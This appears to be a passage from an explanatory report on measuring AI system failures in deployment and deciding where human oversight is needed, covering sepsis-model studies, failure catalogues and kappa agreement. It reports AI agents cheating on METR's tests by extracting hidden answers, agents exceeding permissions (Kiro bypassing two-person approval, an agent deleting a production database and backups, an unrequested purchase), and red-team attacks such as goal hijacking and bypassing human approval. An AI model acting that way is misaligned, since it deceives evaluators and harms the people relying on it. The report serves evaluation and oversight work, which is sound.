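# Measuring where AI systems fail in use and where human oversight is still needed

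## Why test scores do not show how a system will fail in use

Organisations now use AI systems for work that has consequences. Hospital software ranks inpatients by their risk of a dangerous complication, and a language model answers customers and moves money. Before release, somebody usually tests the system on cases with known answers and reports a score, such as the share it got right. The score is useful for comparing systems, but it is a poor guide to how a system will perform in real work. The cases, users and surrounding software are different there, and a correct result often has to meet requirements the test did not check. Evaluation in use is meant to measure how often a system fails in real work, in which cases, and whether the people around it notice. Organisations use the findings to decide which cases a person must still check, approve or take over.

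Some of these systems only predict a score or a label, and a person acts on it. An *agent* is an AI system that takes several steps towards a goal and acts through tools, which are other software it can operate, such as a database or a payment service. For example, a retailer might use an agent to decide 10,000 refund requests a month. The agent would read each customer's message, look up the order, apply the refund policy, and pay or refuse the refund.

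A *failure* is an output or action that breaks a stated requirement of the task, whether or not harm follows. If the agent refunds an item outside the return period, that is a failure even if a manager would have made the refund out of goodwill. *Operating conditions* are the inputs, users, tools, permissions and surroundings for which the organisation has approved the system. The retailer might approve its agent for requests in English about orders from its own website, with a limit on each payment.

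A *blind spot* is a definable subset of cases in which the system fails far more often than its average, but its operators don't notice and its confidence score doesn't reflect the failures. For example, the agent might misread foreign-currency orders while reporting the same high confidence as it does elsewhere. *Degraded performance* means results worse than those at approval, whether temporary or lasting. For example, the agent might wrongly refuse more customers for a week because the warehouse has changed the format of its delivery records. *Human oversight* is a person's ability to understand, check, stop, correct or reverse what a system does. A clerk has this ability if they can open a decision, see the order behind it and cancel the payment, but not if they receive only a daily total.

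### Three forms of oversight

The forms of oversight differ in when the person steps in. Under *approval before the action*, the agent prepares a refund and a clerk releases it. If the clerk spots a wrong payment, it never leaves the account, but every customer waits and the clerk's hours limit how many requests can be handled.

*Watching while the system works* lets the agent make payments and lets a person stop it. This suits faults with a visible sign, such as a sudden run of large payments, but a single refund to the wrong customer looks like any other refund.

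In an *audit afterwards*, someone samples finished cases and checks them against the records. This is too late to save the money unless the retailer can claim it back, but it may be the only time anyone looks at the cases that seemed fine.

All of this assumes that someone knows when to overrule the system. At the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that users will need guidance and training to make that judgment.

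### How a score and a failure rate come apart

The refund agent's good test score will carry over to live requests only if the test matches live use in several respects, and a mismatch can occur in any one of them separately.

An agent's overall success rate depends on the mix of cases it handles. If it handles simple returns well and damaged-goods claims badly, it will score higher on a test set with a smaller share of damaged-goods claims than it will in live use, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

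Customers also write to the agent differently from test authors, who tend to state a request clearly and once. Customers leave out the order number, ask about two parcels in one message, or come back angry after a refusal.

An agent's tools can also fail in ways that a test may not show. The order database in a test may be a frozen copy that always responds, while the live one can time out or return an old record, and the agent may then pay based on what it received. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research observed at the National Academies workshop that current evaluation methods tend to focus narrowly on models rather than complete systems, so many tests do not cover faults like these.

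A language model can also respond differently to the same input, so one correct run on a test case is weak evidence about the next run. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists this variability and the variety of real interactions among the limits of controlled tests before release.

The last mismatch, probably the easiest to overlook, is that the scoring rule can cover less than the job requires. A test of the refund agent might check only whether its decision to pay or refuse matches a clerk's. The agent must also send the right amount to the right account and give a reason the customer can follow, so it can agree with the clerk on every test case and still fail at the job. Wallach argued that such gaps arise because evaluators usually measure what is easy to measure.

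### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, built a model that gives each inpatient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every few minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model before anyone outside Epic had adequately evaluated it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019. It compared the scores the model had produced with cases of sepsis, identified by federal surveillance criteria or by diagnostic codes supported by clinical signs.

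Wong and colleagues' main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and at the hospital's alert threshold the model missed 1,709 of them, a sensitivity of 33%. Yet it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. About 12% of those alerts were right, so clinicians would have had to evaluate roughly eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group for whom an alert would have been most useful.

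A badly chosen threshold cannot explain the low AUROC, because that measure covers every possible threshold. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, attributed the result to how Epic had defined sepsis and its timing. Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition differed from the university's and, in his view, was not the clinically meaningful one.

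A sepsis model's test score can depend heavily on how early its predictions must come to be counted. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the same model under three rules on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations. The AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, 0.62 when they counted only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only predictions from before the first sign that clinicians were treating or testing for it.

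Antibiotic orders were among the model's inputs, and in 85% of the sepsis hospitalisations some sign of treatment preceded the formal criteria. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the model's score goes up. If the patient then meets the criteria, the evaluation counts this as a successful prediction, even though the doctor did not need it. The model also had less data early in a stay, which may explain some of the drop.

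Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) compared it with the first across 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the new model on its own patients. The new version had a higher AUROC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a quite different share of cases. Over a twelve-hour prediction window, clinicians would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each true case.

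Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) re-examined the scoring rule, this time for the second version of the model, in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The usual method uses one score per patient, the highest before sepsis onset. But clinicians receive alerts one at a time, so the researchers also scored the predictions hour by hour, then again with alerts muted for eight hours after each alarm, as many hospitals do. Muting hurts performance because an early false alarm can silence a later true one.

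| Version and study | Predictions that count | AUROC | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, Kamran and colleagues | All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% |
| First, same study | Before sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% |
| First, same study | Before signs of treatment | 0.47 | 5% |
| Second, Tuttle and colleagues | Highest score per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Second, same study | Hour by hour | 0.62 | 4% |
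| Second, same study | Hour by hour, with muting | 0.53 | not reported |

The figures for the second version come from a preprint on one regional hospital group that had not tuned the model to its patients. At four hospital systems that had tuned it, the AUROC per prediction stayed between 0.75 and 0.85 over a twelve-hour horizon. The AUROC fell in both studies, but the difference between their results leaves the size of the drop uncertain.

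The 2021 figures show a limit of requiring human approval before an action. Formally, a clinician reviewed every alert before acting, but only an alert prompted that review. The model missed 1,709 cases, so those patients depended on doctors and nurses noticing the problem themselves.

### Agents on open research questions

With language-model agents, the scoring rule can miss even more because the work is longer and harder to specify. Most tests of whether agents can do AI research set a metric in advance and have a program check it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting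 shifts in the data that reaches a model for tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing credits and access to the open web. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The agents searched the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished documents, and they needed a human to patch only one software bug. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had made a prediction on this point had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents would have scored close to full marks on a test of these engineering steps alone.

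The original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a reject and a strong reject. They criticised the agents' judgement. The agents had used small synthetic or hand-picked data, and one had tried a few detection signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work. AI reviewing tools had raised many of the same problems while there was still time to fix them, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, and never started again. They also lost track of explicit instructions. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. No error message flagged any of these problems, so someone who knew the subject had to read the papers to find them.

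Two papers are too few to give a failure rate. The graders knew that an AI had written the texts and had worked on the same questions. The AI had to produce a paper and had no option to report that its attempt had failed. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. However, most of the failures recurred when one question was rerun with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This evidence is enough to show that success at the checkable steps did not carry over to the whole task, at least with models from mid-2026.

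### What better models fix

Some of these failures will go away as models improve. The second sepsis model beat the first at every site. In the research experiment, pilot runs without extended reasoning produced worse literature reviews and much worse prose than the main runs. A more capable refund agent should handle muddled messages better and recover more often from a failed database call. It is unclear whether stronger models will also abandon a bad research plan when they should, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs to find out. In separate work on standard benchmarks, they also found that models remain poor at detecting whether they have succeeded, even as their accuracy has risen.

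Other causes sit in the deployment. Take the share of alerts that are right. If *p* is the share of patients with sepsis, then

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)),

where specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who get no alert. At MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland and one of the four sites in the 2026 comparison, sensitivity was 0.60, specificity 0.96 and *p* 1.8%, which makes about one alert in five correct. Move that same performance to Oregon Health & Science University, where *p* was 6.4%, and about half the alerts would be correct. In reality the Oregon figure was 26%, because specificity there was only 0.88. Wong and colleagues suggest that the more complex patients of large referral centres are harder to predict. So the hospital's patients push the number in two directions, and no vendor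 can state it in advance.

Performance also depends on laboratory routines. The second version gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and 30% of sepsis encounters at Michigan were excluded from the study for that reason. Even good alerts may be unusable if a hospital lacks the staff to handle them. Michigan paused the first version's alerts in April 2020, weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives a changed mix of patients as one possible cause and notes that even accurate alerts can disrupt a ward that is short of resources.

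A better model also does not fix a wrong definition of success. If Epic had trained a far stronger model on billing codes, the model would only have been better at predicting billing codes. The retailer has the same problem if it scores its agent only on "pay" or "refuse". The retailer also has to decide permissions, payment limits and how much time a clerk has for each case, whichever model it buys.

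### The order of the work

The test score is only a starting point for evaluating the invented refund agent. The retailer's evaluators next write down what counts as a failure and sort the failures they find, because otherwise two people checking the same refund may disagree. They can then estimate how often the agent fails on live requests and look for groups of requests where it does much worse than its average. They also repeat identical requests and disrupt the agent's tools to see how its behavior changes. They keep measuring after release because customers, policies and the model will change.

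None of that shows whether a clerk would catch the errors. The evaluators have to measure this separately, with real clerks working at a realistic pace. The retailer needs those results before it can write a defensible rule for which refunds need a person and at what point. It has to reopen the rule whenever the evidence or the agent changes.

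## Defining failure and sorting failures into categories

Before the retailer's evaluators can count the hypothetical refund agent's failures, they must write down four things: the operating conditions, the unit they count, what qualifies as a failure, and who decides whether the agent handled a case correctly. If they leave any of these open, two careful people can review the same month of refunds and report different failure rates.

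Evaluators use the operating conditions to decide how to count a case. The retailer has approved its agent only for requests in English. If a customer writes in Polish and the agent wrongly refuses a refund, evaluators can reasonably count a failure of the agent or of whatever should have kept the message from reaching it. They should not leave the case out, because the customer has still lost money.

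A failure rate can be per answer, per action or per task. The agent gets 300 of its 10,000 monthly requests wrong, which is 3%. Suppose it takes six actions per request and each failed request contains one wrong action. It then gets 300 of 60,000 actions wrong, which is 0.5%. Both rates are correct, but the retailer needs the first to predict how many requests will go wrong. The unit also mattered in the sepsis studies, where the second version of Epic's model looked much better when researchers scored it once per patient than when they scored every hourly prediction.

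The criterion lists every requirement a case must meet, including which permissions the agent may use. The evaluators also need a rule for requests the agent never finishes. The retailer may want the agent to hand difficult requests to a clerk, but if handovers never count as failures, an agent that hands over every request has a failure rate of zero.

Finally, somebody has to supply the *reference label*, the judgement of right or wrong that evaluators score a case against. For refunds, this could be a senior clerk who sees the order, the delivery record and the policy. A *model judge*, a language model that scores another system's outputs, is cheaper but adds its own errors. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three model judges received the same final responses and correct answers but still disagreed about why runs had failed.

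### One model, three scores

The criterion can matter more than anything else in an evaluation. METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, reports a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It does not measure how long the model can keep running.

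In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found the model cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, to score better. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected this more often than in any public model it had run in the same agent software. The estimate then depended on how METR scored those runs:

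| How METR scored cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Every row uses the same model and runs. Under the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The most lenient rule makes the estimate more than twenty times larger.

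The strict rule suits someone who wants to hand over work and needs the model to follow instructions. The lenient rule is hard to defend as a measure of skill, since copying a hidden answer does not show that the model could do the work. Discarding the runs left METR without data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so a retailer that repeated the test with its own instructions might see a different rate.

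The retailer could face a similar choice. Suppose that, besides making the 300 wrong refunds, the agent pays 200 customers the correct amount but splits each refund into two payments to stay under its limit. The failure rate is 5% if these cases count as failures, 3% if they count as successes, and about 3.1% if the evaluators discard them. If the limit in the written requirements applies to the whole refund, these cases are failures. If it applies only to each payment, the agent has broken no rule and the retailer has found a gap in its criterion.

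### Building a catalogue from cases

The retailer cannot tell from a failure rate what to repair, so the evaluators sort the failures into *failure modes*. These are recurring ways of failing, described clearly enough that two people would recognise the same cases. Borrowing an existing list of failure modes is faster than building one from cases, but a list written for other systems may lack the categories that matter for refunds.

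Evaluators first read a random sample of failures and write a short note on each, without any fixed categories. Notes on the refund agent might read "counted the return period from the order date" or "relied on a delivery record that was three days old". The evaluators then group the notes that describe the same breakdown and write a *codebook*, which contains a definition of each failure mode, the evidence a coder needs to see, and a rule for distinguishing it from the most similar mode. The entry for "wrong start date" might cover every case in which the agent counted from anything other than delivery, except those in which the delivery record was out of date, which belong under "stale data". The evaluators then apply the codebook to the same sample, look for cases that fit no mode or more than one, and revise the codebook.

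Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted failures between agents and the people who use or encounter them into modes. Two researchers wrote notes on 200 random incidents, grouped them, and recoded the same incidents after each revision. The definitions settled after more than sixteen rounds. The researchers split a mode when its incidents differed in what the user could have done. For example, "no timely intervention" covers cases where nobody had time to stop the agent, while "intervention or handoff failure" covers cases where someone tried and the agent carried on. They merged modes that described the same breakdown from different positions.

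### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Once the definitions stop changing, two people code the same cases without consulting each other. The share of cases on which they agree is a poor measure of how clear the codebook is, because they would agree on many cases by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept to their own overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

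Suppose two of the retailer's clerks look at 100 wrong refunds and decide whether each one shows the mode "stale data":

| | Second clerk: yes | Second clerk: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First clerk: yes** | 20 | 10 |
| **First clerk: no** | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. Each says yes to 30% of the cases. By chance they would both say yes in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases and both say no in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so *p*ₑ is 0.58. Kappa is then 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which indicates much weaker agreement than the 80% suggests.

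The gap between percent agreement and kappa is wider for rare modes. If the clerks both say yes to one refund, both say no to 93, and each says yes alone to three, they agree on 94% of refunds, but kappa is only about 0.22. They agree that most refunds do not show the mode, but mostly disagree about which ones do. If kappa is low, the evaluators should rewrite the definition or merge the mode with another before they count anything. A high kappa shows only that the clerks apply the definition alike, and they could still share a mistake about the refund policy.

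Some failures are hard to classify. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged failures in groups of cooperating agents. Their agreement on whether the agents had grounded what they told each other, or had stated things without checking them, was only 0.398 on a version of kappa for more than two raters.

### Twelve failure modes from 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues took their cases from two public collections of press-reported AI incidents, the AIAAIC repository (2,249 records) and the AI Incident Database (1,505). They searched the combined 3,754 records by the names of 98 agent products, by the collections' own "agentic" tag, and by the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. The searches returned 979 records, or 950 after they removed duplicates.

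They then checked each candidate against its sources and excluded 255. In 135 of these the system was not an agent, in 52 no actual failure or harm had occurred, and in 68 the problem had not arisen between the agent and people. This left 695 incidents. Two researchers had independently screened 50 of the candidates, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.85.

To see what their searches had missed, the researchers screened 280 of the remaining 2,775 records and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the same proportion holds for the rest, the searches missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of the relevant ones. Because all 23 fitted the existing failure modes, these omissions matter more for the counts than for the list of modes.

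The definition of an agent is broad, and the incidents range from chatbots that gave false information to software that deleted databases. Wang and colleagues coded autonomy as low when the user took part at each step, and as high when the agent took the lead and the user only delegated, approved or watched. They coded autonomy as low in 453 of the 695 incidents and high in 242. One incident can show several failure modes, so the counts below add up to more than 695.

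| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | Low / high autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **During interaction** | | | | |
| Unclear agent role | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 63 / 25 | 0.93 |
| Unclear provenance | Users cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 184 / 40 | 0.92 |
| Limited visibility | Users cannot see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 / 19 | 0.85 |
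| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 / 36 | 0.85 |
| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 261 | 170 / 91 | 0.89 |
| **When wrong** | | | | |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 114 / 38 | 0.80 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late for anyone to stop it | 60 | 6 / 54 | 0.91 |
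| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent or take over, and it does not work | 42 | 25 / 17 | 0.91 |
| No effective repair | Those affected cannot undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 / 20 | 0.79 |
| **Over time** | | | | |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | Behaviour moves away from the intended role over repeated use | 56 | 43 / 13 | 0.74 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Access that a user gave for one purpose carries over to others | 44 | 16 / 28 | 0.89 |
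| Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they used to manage | 54 | 49 / 5 | 0.81 |

The kappas come from 139 incidents, a fifth of the total, and the kappa for autonomy level was 0.95. These values are high, but the two coders had also written the codebook and argued over it for sixteen rounds. A new coder working only from the written definitions would probably agree with them less often.

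The largest failure mode is boundary violation. In one incident, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. If the agent had only had permission to search, it would have returned a list instead.

All twelve modes appeared at both levels of autonomy, but they took different forms. At low autonomy, an undetected failure was usually an output that looked fine, such as Deloitte's A$440,000 report for an Australian government department, which included fabricated references. At high autonomy, the error could carry into later steps. The coding agent of Lovable, a tool that builds applications, wrote a login check with its logic reversed, and more than 170 applications went live with the flaw. Repair also differs, because a company can in principle correct a false statement, but it can undo an action only if what it needs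 to do so still exists.

"No timely intervention" shows the sharpest contrast, appearing in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%) and 6 of the 453 low-autonomy ones (1%). Boundary violations make up about 38% of each group. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of such differences, because the counts reflect which failures became public. They also caution that the high-autonomy incidents mostly come from later years, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems. But the contrast fits their proposed explanation that an agent with more autonomy does more between the points where a person is involved.

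Wang and colleagues' main claim is that the way an organisation deploys an agent determines what people can see, stop and undo, so the same model can fail differently in different deployments. The individual cases make this plausible, but the study does not test it because it never compares one model on one task under two sets of permissions. They recommend that experiment. They also accept that every mode appears at both levels partly because they derived the modes from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents.

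### Kiro and PocketOS

Two of the high-autonomy incidents involve permissions granted for another purpose. According to Wang and colleagues, an engineer at Amazon Web Services assigned Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a bug in December 2025, and it inherited the engineer's elevated access. That access let Kiro bypass the usual requirement that two people approve changes to live systems. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and an Amazon service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours.

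In the PocketOS incident, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor was working on a routine task in a test environment. It used an access token that the company had obtained for managing web domains, but that also gave permission to delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's production database and every backup stored at the same level.

Wang and colleagues use Kiro as an example of overextended authority and PocketOS as an example of no timely intervention. PocketOS also fits "no effective repair", because the backups were lost with the database. Both accounts come from incident records and press reports, so the details are only as reliable as those sources.

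Both incidents could have happened with a competent model. Even a very good one with the same token could have deleted the database, though perhaps less often. The retailer should therefore include permissions in its failure catalogue. If the token that lets the refund agent read orders also lets it change them, the retailer should add an entry before anything goes wrong.

### Why reported incidents do not give a failure rate

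Wang and colleagues' counts cover published incidents, so the table is not a reliable guide to how agents usually fail. Before an incident is published, somebody has to notice it, talk about it outside the organisation, and find a journalist or researcher who thinks it is interesting. This is more likely for severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language stories. Failures that a company catches internally are rarely published, and failures that nobody notices cannot be. The 300 wrong refunds a month, for example, would probably not produce a published record.

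The two collections do not overlap much. In a small comparison, Wang and colleagues found 20 records with "agent" in the title in one and 16 in the other, but only six incidents appeared in both.

The failure rate is also unknown, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident in the same period. The 261 boundary violations could come from a very common fault or from a rare one in products with millions of users. To estimate a rate, the retailer has to sample its own cases.

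Both collections also omit much of what an evaluator would want to know, including how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it had taken since the last human input, whether a checkpoint existed and whether anyone could undo the result. Wang and colleagues had to reconstruct the autonomy level from news reports.

Incident collections are good at showing which kinds of failure are possible. One well-documented case is enough to add a failure mode to the retailer's list.

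### Catalogues from traces and from red teams

An organisation that runs its own agents can study their *traces*, the recorded sequences of steps, tool calls and outputs, which are better material than press reports. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used traces to build MAST, a catalogue of failures in systems where several language-model agents work together. They analysed seven such systems on more than 200 tasks with six expert annotators, and identified 14 failure modes. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88 between human coders and 0.77 for a model judge.

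*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) briefly defines MAST's three categories. System design issues include agents that violate their task or role, or that lack a stopping condition. Inter-agent misalignment covers breakdowns in coordination, such as one agent ignoring what another has said. Task verification covers missing or wrong checks of results. These categories point much more directly to something an engineer can fix than "boundary violation" does, but they provide little information about the customer.

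Traces of successful runs make it possible to check whether a supposed failure mode is associated with failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations. With Google's Gemini-3-Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of successful traces and 59% of failed ones. Someone who read only the failed runs would have found repetition in more than half of them and might have mistaken it for a cause of failure. Verification failures, by contrast, strongly predicted that a run would fail. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) bases its catalogue only on incorrect runs and acknowledges that it does not capture all the problems that can occur in correct ones. The retailer's evaluators should therefore code some correct refunds as well. They may find that the agent often reads an old delivery record but usually reaches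 the correct decision by luck.

Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses, started from what could go wrong. For the first version of its taxonomy, in April 2025, it interviewed practitioners and did threat modelling, which means working through a system's design and asking how someone could misuse each part. Unlike an incident database, this approach can cover failures that have not happened yet, but some of the entries are guesses.

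Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) compares the taxonomy with twelve months of attacks on deployed agents. The findings confirmed some predictions, disproved others, and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. The team added seven categories. One is *goal hijacking*, in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal. Another is *session context contamination*, in which an attacker plants information early in a session that biases later steps. Bypassing human approval was the failure the team exploited most consistently.

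Red teamers choose their attacks and keep trying, so that last result shows what a determined attacker could achieve. It does not show that approval fails most often in ordinary use. The retailer needs this catalogue because its refund agent faces some fraudsters, but most of the agent's 300 wrong refunds probably involve customers who are not attacking it.

### How many failures are silent?

A *silent failure* produces no error message or other visible sign when it happens. *MAESTRO* notes that wrong runs in multi-agent systems often complete without any hard error signal, which suggests that silent failures are common. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, collects 50 incidents, 36 from public records and 14 that Bajaj composed from anonymised patterns in companies. Bajaj classed 19 of the 36 public incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring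 alert fired and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

That figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of AI failures that are silent. Even if the 36 were a random sample, the 95% interval would be about 37% to 68%. But they are not random, because Bajaj found them in court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company reports and the press. Failures that an alert catches within minutes seldom end up in court, so the sample may overstate the silent share. It also leaves out failures that nobody has discovered, which makes it understate that share. It is impossible to tell from the sample which effect is larger.

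Part of the result also follows from the definitions. Five of the 36 incidents are failures of evaluation itself, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without them, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) are silent. In the abstract, Bajaj instead calls operational failures the class that is silent by definition, but in the body of the paper describes their detection as delayed. The sample also includes the UK Post Office's Horizon system, accounting software dating from 1999, although Bajaj describes the incidents as language-model failures.

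Bajaj assigned the labels alone, then asked a second person to code 20 of the incidents. They agreed on all 20 (kappa = 1.00), but the second coder received only the definitions of the six failure classes and sorted incidents into those. Nobody else checked whether an incident was silent, the label that the 53% depends on. Adding the 14 composed incidents changes the figure little, to 52%, but provides no independent support for it because Bajaj wrote them.

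The paper more usefully distinguishes failures that go unnoticed because nobody has installed a check that would reveal them from failures that no check on the organisation's existing signals could reveal. Air Canada's chatbot, one of Bajaj's examples, told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare retroactively when no such policy existed. That failure was of the first kind, because no component compared the chatbot's claims with the actual policy. The refund agent could make the same mistake, and the retailer could add that comparison to catch it.

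### What each entry needs

Evaluators can sort failures using only a name and a definition, but to decide what to do about a failure, they also need to know how bad it is, how often it happens, whether anyone would notice it or could undo it, and who it harms. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses similar factors to judge which actions need the closest monitoring. It lists financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible. Whether actions through another company's software are reversible depends on that company.

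Two entries in the refund agent's catalogue might look like this, with invented figures:

| | Pays the wrong customer | Leaves out the reason for a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | High: about $400 per case | Low: about $2 of a clerk's time |
| **Frequency** | 10 a month | 200 a month |
| **Detectability** | Half go unnoticed | 60% go unnoticed |
| **Reversibility** | Only if the recipient returns the money | A clerk can send a second message |
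| **Who is harmed** | The right customer and the retailer | The customer |

The last row matters because the person harmed may have no way to report the failure. In one of Wang and colleagues' incidents, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the member's place. That member had no connection with the agent or its user. A retailer that looked only at complaints made to its agent would miss such people.

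### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have long used a method called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to identify how a system could fail. A team goes through the system part by part, asks how each part could fail and what that would cause further along, and writes down the existing safeguards. This makes the team think about failures that have not yet occurred. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* reports that Microsoft's red team used an FMEA to produce its first list of failures.

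In a common version, the team then scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect. It multiplies the scores to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000, and deals with the highest-scoring modes first.

The trouble is that these scores are ordinal, which means that they give an order but not a distance. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nothing makes it exactly twice as bad. Multiplication treats it as if it were. Suppose the retailer's team scores the two entries like this:

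| | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pays the wrong customer** | 8 | 3 | 5 | 120 |
| **Leaves out the reason** | 3 | 8 | 6 | 144 |

The scores rank missing explanations as the more urgent problem, but the estimates in the earlier table put payments to the wrong customer first. Unnoticed payments to the wrong customer cost 10 × $400 × 0.5 = $2,000 a month, while unnoticed missing explanations cost 200 × $2 × 0.6 = $240. Each wrong payment costs 200 times as much as a missing explanation, but its severity score is less than three times as high.

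The ranking also depends on arbitrary labels. If the team had rated the severity of a wrong payment 10 instead of 8, the product would be 150 and wrong payments would come first, even though the agent would be the same and a wrong payment would still be the more severe of the two failures.

Severity weights have the same weakness. Bajaj proposes a failure budget, a maximum weighted number of failures per 1,000 requests. A critical failure counts as 3, a high one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. One critical failure therefore counts as much as six low ones, but that ratio isn't based on any measurement of harm. Such scores can also look more exact than they are. In a worked example, Bajaj calculates that a credit system with 100,000 requests has used 50% of its budget, but the paper's formula gives 5%.

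Multiplication is fine when the numbers are real quantities, such as cases per month, dollars per case and the share of cases that go unnoticed, but dollars leave out some harms, such as the loss of privacy when a refund to the wrong person reveals what somebody bought. Until the retailer has measured these quantities, it can keep the ratings in separate columns, deal first with the failure modes that are both severe and irreversible, and use frequency only to order the modes within each group.

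## Estimating how often the system fails

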